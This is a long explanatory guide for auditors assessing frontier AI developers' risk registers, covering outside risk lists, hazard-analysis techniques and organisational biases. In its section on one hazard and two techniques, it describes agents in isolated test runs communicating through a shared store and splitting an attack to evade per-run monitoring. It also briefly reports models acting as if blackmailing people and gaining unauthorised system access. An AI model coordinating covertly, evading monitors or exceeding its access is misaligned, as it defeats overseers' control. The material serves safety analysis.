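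The median score for identifying risks was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest, at 7%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four types of risk, usually from the four that the EU's code specifies. Most did not explain their choice. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not explain how the risks they left out failed to meet them.

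The scores for finding new risks were even lower, with every company at 10% or less. Amazon and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA mentioned tests for "emerging risks". None described a process designed to discover types of risk it had not already listed.

The industry's youth explains only part of the low scores on SaferAI's demanding standard. A company that matched the best existing framework on every identification criterion would have scored 47%, about three times the median. Two limits affect the study's ranking of companies. The researchers scored whether a framework contained a commitment but could not judge how well the company carried it out, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

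For the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to June 2026 and asked outside experts to grade it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-minus.

The lists of known risks had grown since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition in late 2025. Anthropic had made no commitments on highly persuasive models, but by March 2026 it had a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which included harmful manipulation among its four main risks. In the previous edition, the institute described Meta's most urgent risks as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control in April 2026. A company can change its mind about excluding a risk within months, which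 is a strong reason to give each exclusion a review date.

The institute found less progress on unknown risks. Neither of Anthropic's two documents specifies a pre-release step for finding new types of risk, although the company draws on outside experts, its own research and monitoring of released models. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other types of risk could cause severe harm. Meta holds exercises to work out whether models with new capabilities pose novel risks. xAI has no explicit process. One of the institute's reviewers criticised the companies' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and their failure to discuss how they choose risks.

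This is only partly independent confirmation of SaferAI's result, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The institute's own reviewers decided the grades.

The frameworks also set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. Anthropic's newer framework applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would fall under the first framework but not the second. A crosswalk that compared only the headings would miss this difference, because it would show both companies as covering cyberattacks.

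The companies' registers may cover more than their frameworks do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers have broader risk policies and use the framework as an extra layer for the most severe dangers. SaferAI's researchers likewise warn that a company with strong internal practice and brief public documents could score badly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has no capability threshold for cyber offence. An outsider who read only that document might report a serious gap, but Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists cyber offence as one of its main risks.

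### Developers' stated risks and recorded incidents

An auditor can also compare a risk list with harm that has already happened. Rao and colleagues did this for the developers of publicly available models. In July 2024, they collected about 460,000 model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits, from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section about risks. Of those 64,116 sections, about 85% contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template's standard text unchanged.

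The remaining cards mentioned risks about 37,000 times, counting repetitions. Rao and colleagues sorted these mentions into the seven MIT domains, along with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They compared both sets with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository. The table gives the shares for three domains.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
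|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), subjects they can test while building a model. These two domains also account for about half of the incidents, so the concern is justified. But developers rarely mentioned malicious use, which depends on what other people do with the model. A register that a company's engineers wrote without help from outside their teams could also neglect malicious use.

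The study shows that people who know a system well can leave out a common type of harm. It doesn't show that companies such as OpenAI or Google overlook malicious use, because most of the models studied do not come from frontier developers and a model card covers much less than a risk register. These companies' frameworks suggest that they do consider it.

The incident data would be a poor guide to catastrophic risks. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns another 7%. These account for nearly all of the 22% classed as malicious use, leaving almost nothing for cyberattacks and weapons. An auditor who chose register entries by these frequencies would demand several on fraud and perhaps none on biological weapons. Slow harms are also hard to see in such data. Only 4% of the incidents concerned damage to society,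 the economy or the environment, compared with 18% of the risks the researchers identified. Rao and colleagues think the researchers are right to look ahead, because this kind of harm takes longer to appear and is harder to trace to its cause.

### Weaknesses that the lists share

Risk lists show how often people mention a danger, which is a poor measure of its size. Nine new documents added about 600 risks to the MIT database in April 2025, and another nine added only about 200 in December, but that doesn't mean the April documents covered three times as much danger. A document adds 20 risks if it divides fraud into 20 varieties, but only one if it treats a pandemic as a single item.

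The 74 lists also depend on each other, so they are much weaker evidence than 74 separate searches would be. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations, and researchers who cite each other tend to borrow each other's categories. The 2022 DeepMind taxonomy, which was the starting point for MIT's subdomains, is one of the documents in the collection.

Multi-agent risks appear in only 7% of the 74 documents, so an auditor who picked five at random would have about a 30% chance of finding this subdomain in at least one. The MIT database also lacked the subdomain in August 2024, so a register could have matched every subdomain at that time and still had no entry for multi-agent risks. In the collection of government documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative rated, most of them from the United States, multi-agent risks and power centralization were among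 the five subdomains with the least coverage. Adding an official list to an academic one may therefore not improve coverage of either risk.

New ideas are also slow to reach the lists. The MIT team reviews suggestions twice a year, but it added a 2023 British government paper on the risks of frontier AI only in December 2025. A fast-moving company could release several models in that time. The database also excludes documents in languages other than English and those that cover only one type of risk, such as a specialist study of how AI could help with biological weapons. An auditor should therefore add a specialist list for each of the most dangerous subdomains and ask the company's own experts what has changed since the list was published.

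Even if the outside list has these weaknesses, a gap found in a crosswalk is informative, because it points to a danger that someone has described and that the company may have no reason for leaving out. But a match is informative only if the company wrote its register without using the list. Slattery and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. The fictional developer could follow this advice in an afternoon by adding nine short entries with the missing titles. Its register would then match all 24 subdomains, although nobody had worked out how any of the nine new risks might lead to harm.

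## Checking that methods for finding unprecedented hazards were really used

Outside lists contain only hazards that somebody has already published. To find others, a company has to search its own systems, and engineers have developed structured techniques for this since the early 1960s. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the frameworks of leading AI developers mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic method. An auditor therefore has to ask for the working papers and judge whether they come from a real search.

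### How the techniques produce new hazards

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method from the chemical industry. A team divides the system into parts, writes down what each part should do, and combines a property of that part, such as flow, with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For a cooling pipe, "no flow" leads the team to ask what could stop the coolant and what would happen next. At an AI developer, applying "less" to a filter for dangerous requests might lead the team to consider the filter reading only the start of a long document. Because the team works through the combinations mechanically, it considers deviations that none of its members has experienced. Recognising the causes and consequences still depends on the members' skill.

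The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker. A facilitator goes through larger parts of the system and asks "what if" questions, using prompts such as timing or amount. For example, the facilitator might ask what would happen if the company withdrew a model while thousands of agents were still using it.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's components, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. This works well for a monitoring service that could crash without anyone noticing, but less well for a model that does exactly what a criminal asks, because no component has failed.

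System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find hazards even when every component works as designed. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams and software, and what information comes back to each controller. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if:

- nobody gives the command
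- someone gives it in the wrong situation
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

In the last step of STPA, analysts look for reasons why each unsafe case might occur, such as a manager's wrong belief about what the system is doing. In STPA, a "hazard" is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An auditor should check which meaning of "hazard" a worksheet uses before comparing the worksheet with the register.

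*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends STPA for risks that arise from feedback loops and cascading effects. It also describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether people or AI systems cause the harm, whether they intend it, and whether one agent or several are involved. A team can vary these dimensions in an existing entry to find scenarios that the entry does not cover. For example, Entry 57 in the fictional register describes people who intentionally misuse one model to attack a power grid. The team could change "people" to "AI systems" or "one" to "several".

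Other techniques start from the harm and work backwards. In a fishbone diagram, the team writes the harm at the head and possible causes along the bones. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that the diagram suits simple chains of causes better than problems such as competition between developers, where causes and effects influence each other. In a premortem, participants imagine that a project has already ended in disaster, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. People who would hesitate to criticise a plan may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure.

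Two techniques draw on developments outside the company. In horizon scanning, staff regularly collect early signs of change, such as a new research result or an unusual use of a competitor's product, and ask what each could mean for their own models. In a scenario exercise, they work through a credible future in detail, such as a year in which the company's agents manage payments for thousands of businesses. Both techniques should identify hazards, and a folder of articles is not evidence that staff identified any.

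Expert elicitation means questioning specialists in a structured way. In the Delphi method, they answer separately, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise their answers. The method is useful for estimates but can make unprecedented hazards harder to find, because an idea that only one expert had may disappear by the final round. An auditor should ask for the first-round answers.

Open-ended red teaming is the only one of these techniques that requires a working model. Testers look for any harmful behaviour, without a fixed list of categories. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge from its training, when it could also use material that the user supplies. The framework recommends that both staff and outsiders test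 the model, with enough expertise, time and access, and that the developer promise not to suppress what outsiders find. A behaviour that the testers failed to produce may still appear after release.

### Starting from what the system can do

HAZOP and similar techniques work best on systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and general-purpose AI has neither. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore organise the search around four aspects of a system:

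- its capabilities, such as planning
- its knowledge of particular fields, such as virology
- its affordances, meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet
- the areas where harm could occur, from individual people to the biosphere

The assessors take one aspect at a time and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, holding the others fixed. For instance, they might imagine that a model has access to all of the company's computers but that its skills and knowledge are unchanged. They then ask what harm the system could do by succeeding at something and by failing. A model that writes excellent code but misunderstands a safety rule could cause harm in both ways at once.

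Next, the assessors examine pairs of aspects, since two that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. Thirty aspects form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest covering the larger groups through known or imagined threats instead of checking every combination. For each threat, the assessors trace the steps forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm.

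Attention to affordances, meaning the tools and access a model receives, is valuable because many companies' frameworks cover them less than what the model can do and tends to do, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A company can quickly create a new hazard by connecting an old model to a new system, without any change in the model's test scores.

The method also produces a record that an auditor can use. For each path to harm, assessors log the starting aspect, the steps, the evidence, their assumptions and any known uncertainties or biases. But Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". The spreadsheet that implements their method was also an early version in initial user testing. The method is a good source of questions, but nobody has shown that it finds more hazards than an ordinary workshop.

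### One hazard, two techniques

Suppose the fictional developer tests its agents' hacking skills by running several hundred copies at once. Each run should be separate, so that agents cannot learn from or work with each other. This example was written with hindsight, since METR found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated in July 2026.

A HAZOP team would begin with the design intent that no information passes between runs. It would then apply the guideword "more" to "information flow" and ask how any information could get through. An engineer might point out that all runs download software from a shared store and can also save files there. An agent could leave a note in the store for the others to read. The agents could then share passwords they had found, or combine their discoveries to break out of the test.

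An STPA team would look at how the company controls the runs. A monitoring team receives a suspicion score for each run and can pause any run that scores too high. The four questions produce four unsafe cases:

- Nobody pauses anything, because each agent carries out only a small, harmless-looking part of an attack.
- The team pauses one run and considers the problem solved while the others continue with the plan.
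- The pause comes after the agent has passed on what it knows.
- The team lifts the pause after checking only that agent's log.

All four have the same underlying cause. The team sees a separate score for each run, so it treats the runs as independent. The two analyses lead to different entries.

| | Entry from HAZOP | Entry from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Agents in separate test runs exchange information through a shared software store, break out of the test and attack a hospital's network | Agents divide an attack on a hospital among many runs; the monitoring team sees nothing suspicious in any one run and fails to stop them |
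| Weakness in controls | Every run can save files to the store | Scores cover one run at a time; the team has no procedure for stopping all runs |
| Likely risk owner | Head of research computing | Head of monitoring |
| Next action | Give each run its own store and look for other hidden channels | Analyse runs together and practise stopping all of them |

If the company acted only on the HAZOP entry, it would close one channel, but the monitoring team would still miss an attack through another. If it acted only on the STPA entry, it would detect coordination sooner but leave the channel open. The company could reasonably merge the two entries if it kept both scenarios and both actions.

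The crosswalk had already shown that multi-agent risks had no entry, but the two techniques also produce a scenario, a weakness and a way to address it.

In a real session, this deviation would be one row among hundreds, and a tired team might have dismissed it as "not credible, runs have no network connection." If the team had written that reason down, an auditor could still have checked whether it was true.

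### What share of hazards the techniques find

The evidence comes mostly from factories and hospitals, and suggests that a single analysis misses a large share of what can go wrong.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from a databank. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55% of the contributing factors in an analysis of the whole plant. The figure was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and only 33% for management and information. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, because they did not compare the incidents with analyses that teams had carried out beforehand.

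The low figure for management and information is worrying for AI developers, since many of their hazards involve unclear responsibilities or wrong beliefs about what a model is doing. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover such factors mainly in general terms. For example, an analysis might list "poor communication" without identifying the specific misunderstanding that leads to an accident.

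Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the work of two teams in English hospitals that had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports.

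Missed doses are an ordinary, known failure, and the hospitals' own database contained reports of them. The teams relied on experience and imagination when they could also have checked those reports. However, reported incidents are an imperfect benchmark, because staff don't report everything and a failure that hasn't happened yet may still be a danger.

In another experiment, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a version of FMEA at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Two groups of five people with matching professional backgrounds worked from the same diagram of the service, with the same facilitators, on the same day. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six hours, including lunch.

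Fewer than half of the hazards on each list had even a partial match on the other. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. A capture-recapture calculation gave a total of about 190 risks, of which the two groups together had found roughly 110.

Both groups also missed problems that earlier work at the service had revealed. The most serious involved communication with other health services, such as family doctors, but the diagram covered only steps under the service's direct control. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it did not fit the structure of the session, and it never reached the final list.

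Potts and colleagues could not separate the effect of the technique from the effects of the people or the time available. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on one workshop, since a company that held only one of the two would have missed many of the other's findings. Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, published three years before the Finnish plant study, had already compared independent analyses of the same object and found clear omissions. One main reason was that analysts using HAZOP follow rules of thumb rather than a procedure that leads everyone to the same answer.

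Some evidence favours STPA. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees by having 21 students apply them to software for train doors, car brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more safety requirements with STPA but took longer. However, a longer list of requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Mylius also describes a pilot of STPA at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot had no comparison group, so another technique might have found the same defects.

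Hardly anyone has measured how well these techniques work for frontier AI. Mylius applied STPA to one AI scenario and found causes of harm missing from an existing safety argument, but that argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which covers systems that adjust their own behaviour, explains that a good test would compare the results of an analysis with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one technique with another. Long studies are particularly difficult at AI companies, which may replace a model within months.

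The 55% and 59% from factories and hospitals are probably too high for unprecedented hazards, because the researchers tested whether teams could foresee events that had already happened somewhere. Using several techniques should help. If two searches each found 55% of the hazards and their omissions were unrelated, together they would miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). In practice they would miss more, since some kinds of hazard are hard to find with any technique.

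### Telling a real search from a ritual

An auditor should start with the worksheets, including drafts and abandoned lines of thought. A real HAZOP produces many rows that identify no hazard, because most combinations of guideword and property are harmless. If every row describes a known risk with an existing control, someone probably filled in the worksheet from the register.

The auditor can then compare the amount of work recorded with the time spent on it. The SWIFT group in London took about two minutes per risk and the FMEA group took between four and five. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time. If a company's file contains 240 analysed deviations from a two-hour meeting, the participants had 30 seconds for each on average.

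The list of participants should give names, jobs and hours of attendance. People who run the system every day know about workarounds that don't appear in any diagram, and outsiders may question what everyone else takes for granted. In the English hospitals, one doctor from outside the FMEA teams noticed that the teams had overlooked failures to check for allergies. But Shebl and colleagues had asked 56 people to comment on the results, and only three replied. An auditor should therefore count only the people who contributed, not everyone invited.

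Rejected ideas are especially good evidence if the team recorded its reasons. An auditor can test a reason such as "Runs cannot communicate because they share no storage", but not one such as "unlikely". The auditor should also ask for topics the team set aside because they did not fit the form, since these can disappear without anyone rejecting them.

An auditor can then trace the session's results to the register. If 11 of 12 serious hazards led to new or revised entries and nobody can explain what happened to the twelfth, the register has a gap, but the session was probably real. Tracing in the other direction also matters, because an entry that supposedly came from a workshop should appear in the workshop's papers.

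The most convincing sign that a method was really used is a result that management did not expect or want. If a session led to a delayed release, an unplanned expense or an argument between two departments, there will be emails and budget changes that would be hard to fake. A real search can also cause no trouble, so the absence of a surprise is only weak evidence that the search was a formality.

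The fictional developer's file on its newest model contains several warning signs. The HAZOP session took place on 14 September 2026, five days after the company had approved the model's release. All seven participants came from the central risk team. Of the 240 rows in the worksheet, 212 have the same wording as those for the previous model, and two still contain that model's name. The session led to no new entries.

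Some of these signs could have innocent explanations. Mylius points out that much of an STPA can be reused for different products. The same is true of a HAZOP, so the auditor should ask what the team reconsidered before it copied the old rows. The company might have held an earlier session that informed the release, or the late session might have improved controls afterwards. A session can also add no entries because the register is already good. That is hard to believe when several sessions in a row add nothing while the models keep changing, because the hospital teams' lists differed so much even for a single, stable process.

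Templates need a similar check. The workbook from Wisakanto and colleagues includes sample hazards, which they describe as illustrations that assessors must supplement. If a company's list contains only those samples, its staff have filled in the form without searching for other hazards.

### When the company can manufacture the evidence

A company that knows what auditors look for can easily fake all of this evidence. A language model can write a plausible worksheet in minutes, with dead ends, rejected ideas and a disagreement between two engineers, so a detailed worksheet doesn't prove that the search was real. Machine-written text doesn't prove fraud either, because companies may use language models legitimately. Mylius expects structured techniques to make it easier for these models to do part of the analysis.

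The risk team would find it harder to fake records it doesn't control, such as calendar entries, the worksheet's version history and invoices from outside experts. The auditor can also interview participants separately and ask each one which idea the group discussed longest. People who spent a day on the analysis should remember roughly the same arguments, though not in the same words.

Better still, the auditor can observe a session. People may work harder with an auditor in the room, so it is best to attend a session that the company had already planned, preferably giving it little notice. The auditor can then see things that the written records may leave out, such as a senior manager who dismisses every unusual suggestion or a facilitator who skips half of the guidewords. If the subject is too sensitive for the auditor, as biological weapons might be, a specialist with clearance could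 attend instead.

The auditor can also have an independent team repeat the analysis for one part of the system. This need not take long, since the longer London workshop took five participants less than a day. An internal auditor should not lead the session, because doing so would compromise their independence.

Differences between the two lists are hard to interpret. Both London groups made genuine attempts, yet less than half of each group's list matched the other's. If the new team finds 20 hazards and the company's worksheet contains nine of them, that is about the overlap to expect from two honest attempts. If the worksheet contains only one, the auditor has a reason to investigate how the company produced it, but not proof that the original session never took place. Any serious hazard that the new team found and the register lacks is a gap, even if the company's own search was sincere.

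## Why registers fill with risks that are easy to count and defend

A search can find a serious hazard that never enters the register. A department has to nominate the hazard, a manager has to accept responsibility for it, and several people may edit the wording. All of them have reasons to prefer risks that they can measure and that will look well managed if something goes wrong.

### Power's argument about blame

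Michael Power of the London School of Economics gives the best-known account of these reasons in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He begins with auditors, whose primary risk is that a company's accounts contain a serious error. Their secondary risk is that they lose money or reputation when someone discovers it. Power argues that professionals, companies and governments spend more and more of their effort on secondary risk.

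The argument is that people expect organisations to control more dangers than before and, after a failure, judge the experts by what everyone has learned since. Experts find it hard to prove that a decision was reasonable once it has turned out badly, but much easier to prove that they followed a procedure. Organisations therefore add procedures that leave records, and staff worry about gaps in the records as well as the danger itself. Because judgement is hard to document and easy to criticise later, experts keep their opinions to themselves or surround them with disclaimers.

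*Business Risk Management in Government*, a paper from the LSE, observes that critics attack public servants for avoiding risks almost as often as for taking them carelessly. More caution would therefore not protect public servants, but following the procedure is a defence against both charges.

Power gives the example of references that universities write for students. These have become blander over the years, so employers learn less from them and hire consultants to investigate applicants. Each referee acts sensibly, but the resulting reference is easy to defend and of little use. The same is true of a register entry that just says "cyber risk".

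Concern for reputation also makes registers longer, because it gives managers a reason to list every small risk. Accountants traditionally judge a matter's importance by how much money is involved, but even a small fine can badly damage a company's reputation. Some of the fictional developer's 45 operational entries may have been added for this reason.

In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) applied these ideas to the financial crisis and criticised companies' risk management for following the "logic of the audit trail". Power argued that this approach is attractive because checking routine controls is hard work but mentally comfortable, whereas imagining a different future is uncomfortable (quoted in Eight to Late's 2012 review of the essay, *The illusion of enterprise risk management*).

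In a later essay for the LSE magazine Risk & Regulation (2011), Power argued that banks had concentrated on their own safety and neglected their links to one another. Registers and risk maps are too simple to show such links. The fictional register has a similar gap on multi-agent risks.

Power explains a pattern but does not measure it. The 2004 lecture relies on examples and on what Power calls an impressionistic reading of old accountancy magazines. Power also concedes that *Organized Uncertainty*, a book on the same subject from before the crisis, did not predict it or look closely at individual organisations.

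### How hard-to-measure risks drop out

Four more specific mechanisms could keep a hazard out of a register or out of sight, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The best-supported explanation is that departments nominate the risks they already measure. In the same issue of Risk & Regulation, Margaret Woods describes case studies of large British organisations, including the Royal Bank of Scotland. Specialists there managed credit, liquidity, insurance, compliance and operational risks separately, in a structure that reflected what the bank had to report to regulators. Woods concluded that this large bureaucracy had failed to identify, communicate or reduce risks that added up across the bank. Board Agenda (2018), a publication for company directors, similarly reports that Goldman Sachs's methods helped managers contain financial risks during the subprime mortgage crisis but gave them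 no information about conflicts of interest.

Both examples come from banks in a crisis, and neither shows how many hazards went unrecorded. The same mechanism can also help a company. In a February 2026 report in the *Discussion Papers* series from CARR, an LSE research centre, Palermo and Pirozzi explore how data and measurement can turn even something as complex as nature into a risk that companies manage. An AI developer could draw attention to a neglected hazard by finding something to count, such as how often its agents make deals with other companies' agents without human review.

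A short list for the board can leave out a risk that the register contains. Entry 57 scores 10 after controls, so it would drop off a top-ten list if ten operational entries scored 12 or more. This could easily happen, because risk matrices tend to rank rare risks low. Managers might then stop proposing risks that never reach the board or get a budget, though this is conjecture. Short lists can also make a severe danger very prominent, as when pandemic influenza topped the British government's assessments for years.

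Lawyers may fear that a written entry will be used in court as proof that the company knew of a danger. Anthropic expressed a version of this fear in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 ahead of its first public share sale, warning that its public statements on AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Those statements were not register entries, however, and Anthropic published them anyway.

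Power suggests that organisations amplify "imagined legal risks" through their own procedures, but doubts that liability is the main reason for bland reports, since defensive habits would survive a change in the law. Julien Etienne's 2015 study, also in the CARR series, gives this doubt some support. Etienne looked at how chemical and oil companies in France and Britain share incident data, and found many obstacles that would be hard to remove even with a protected forum. The idea that lawyers keep hazards out of internal registers is still conjecture. Lawyers also have a reason to want hazards included, because a company that overlooked an obvious danger may look worse in court than one that recorded it and acted.

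The last mechanism is that a risk without a control looks like an admission of failure. Its score is the same before and after controls, and the owner has to explain this at every review. The owner could avoid the embarrassment by merging the entry with a better-managed one or by listing a control that does very little, such as an annual training course. This is also conjecture. The British government cited a SARS plan that may never have existed, but embarrassment is only one of many possible reasons. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

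All four mechanisms work against unprecedented hazards, because these hazards usually have no established measure, a low likelihood score, no proven control and an alarming description.

### What AI companies tell investors

Without access to the registers, outsiders can still compare what AI companies tell investors with what they write about safety.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that 43% of companies described AI as a material risk, although only 23% described it as part of their main business. Companies mostly described legal and competitive risks, often in vague or standard wording. Many technology companies blamed harm to society on misuse by other people and rarely acknowledged their own role. The qualitative part of the study covered only 50 companies.

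Anthropic's prospectus is much more specific. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus mentions possible threats to humanity and models that behave as if they were blackmailing people. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour about catastrophe. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400.

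The harm in these passages is often ultimately a loss to Anthropic. The company warns that if its safety measures fail to keep pace with its models, the consequences could include safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational damage, all of which could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a purer case of secondary risk, in which the company's position on AI safety could itself provoke a political backlash or disproportionate regulation.

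Anthropic has also published a report evaluating how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose. It covers safeguards such as monitoring how staff use models and securing model weights. The company therefore describes danger from its models as a catastrophic risk in this report and as a cost to shareholders in another document.

A prospectus has to cover what could hurt an investment, and in the United States investors can sue if it omits something important, so this contrast is not evidence that Anthropic cares more about its shareholders than about the public. Fear of litigation probably made the prospectus longer, though it might make an internal register shorter. An auditor can check which of the two documents the register resembles by taking ten hazards from the safety report, finding the matching register entries and comparing the consequences.

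Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company considerably downplays the danger. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a public register of 103 AI risks that focuses on who is harmed. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti created the register and so has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check it. The register draws on investigations, court cases, and media and technical reports, so it is better at revealing neglected victims than unprecedented hazards.

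### Testing the fictional register

Of the fictional developer's 60 entries, 75% are operational, legal or security risks, 15% are product harms and 10% are catastrophic risks. The low share of catastrophic entries doesn't by itself prove that any are missing. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and a company has hundreds of suppliers, contracts and machines that can fail but far fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

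The share is also easy to change without making anyone safer. If the company split biological misuse into ten entries, one per pathogen, it would have 15 catastrophic entries out of 69, or 22%. If it deleted 30 trivial operational entries instead, the share would rise to 20%. The number of entries does not reflect effort either, because one catastrophic entry may have 40 people working on it while ten operational ones share a single manager.

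Checking whose loss each entry describes is more informative. The auditor reads the consequences the company used to grade severity and notes who suffers them. This test is stricter than the crosswalk's matching rule, because an entry on a biased hiring tool can mention the rejected applicants even if the company graded its severity by the cost of a settlement.

| Group | Entries | Only the company's loss | Other people's loss as well |
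|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, legal and security | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| Product harms | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Catastrophic | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 51 | 9 |

The total of 51 out of 60, or 85%, overstates the problem because 44 of those entries are operational. For many of them, such as a dispute over office rent, the company's loss is the right one to record. The auditor should concentrate on the other seven. One, on false medical information, lists complaints and a fine but no injured patients. Another is the theft of model weights, which the company graded by the value of its lost technology. If a hostile state removed the stolen model's safeguards, most of the harm would fall on other people.

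The company may reply that its register is supposed to cover only business risks. Whether that reply holds depends partly on the company's legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. An auditor of a company with that duty has a strong argument that the register should include those people's losses.

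The auditor should also note who causes the harm in each entry. In four of the six catastrophic entries (biological misuse, chemical misuse, cyber offence and theft of weights), the culprit is an outsider, but the company's own choices contribute to these risks too. An entry on misuse could record that the company released a model before its filter was ready, which would suggest a different control from an entry that mentions only criminals.

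The auditor can check whether departments tend to nominate risks they already measure by asking when each department began tracking the figures in its entries. Suppose 40 of the 45 operational entries use a figure the department tracked before it nominated the risk, but only one of the six catastrophic entries does. Part of that gap is expected, because ordinary failures produce data. The auditor can then interview department heads separately and ask which risks worry them but have no figures. If 12 interviews produce five plausible hazards that aren't in the register, the nomination process is probably filtering them out.

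Entries without effective controls are informative too. If all 60 entries list a control and show a lower score after it, someone may have edited the register to make it look better. A company developing a new technology should have at least a few risks it does not yet know how to reduce. An entry that states "no effective control" and includes a research plan is a good sign.

### Deleted entries and earlier drafts

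The current register does not show what the company removed, so the auditor should ask for saved copies from earlier dates. If the company never reuses identifiers, gaps in the numbering also show that entries were deleted.

Suppose the fictional developer has deleted or merged 16 of the 61 operational entries ever on its register (26%) and 4 of the 10 catastrophic ones (40%). The gap may reflect a bias against catastrophic risks, but with so few entries it could also be chance. If the company removed each entry with a probability of 26%, whatever its type, it would still lose at least four of the ten catastrophic entries about a quarter of the time. The reasons for the four removals are better evidence of whether the company is biased than the percentages are.

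Three of the reasons are sound, since two entries duplicated others and one concerned a product that the company had abandoned. The fourth is a problem because the company lost a hazard it had already identified. An entry from 2025 described trading agents from several companies that react to each other and bring down a payment system. The company merged it into an entry on outages at suppliers, and two edits later the text mentioned only suppliers. This explains why the crosswalk found nothing on multi-agent risks.

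Drafts can show how an entry changed before it was final. An early draft of the entry on medical information might read, "Patients stop taking a prescribed drug because of the chatbot's advice, and some die." The final version reads, "Inaccurate health content leads to complaints and regulatory attention." The category is the same, but the entry no longer mentions patients, its severity has fallen from 5 to 3, and its owner is now the head of legal affairs instead of the head of health products.

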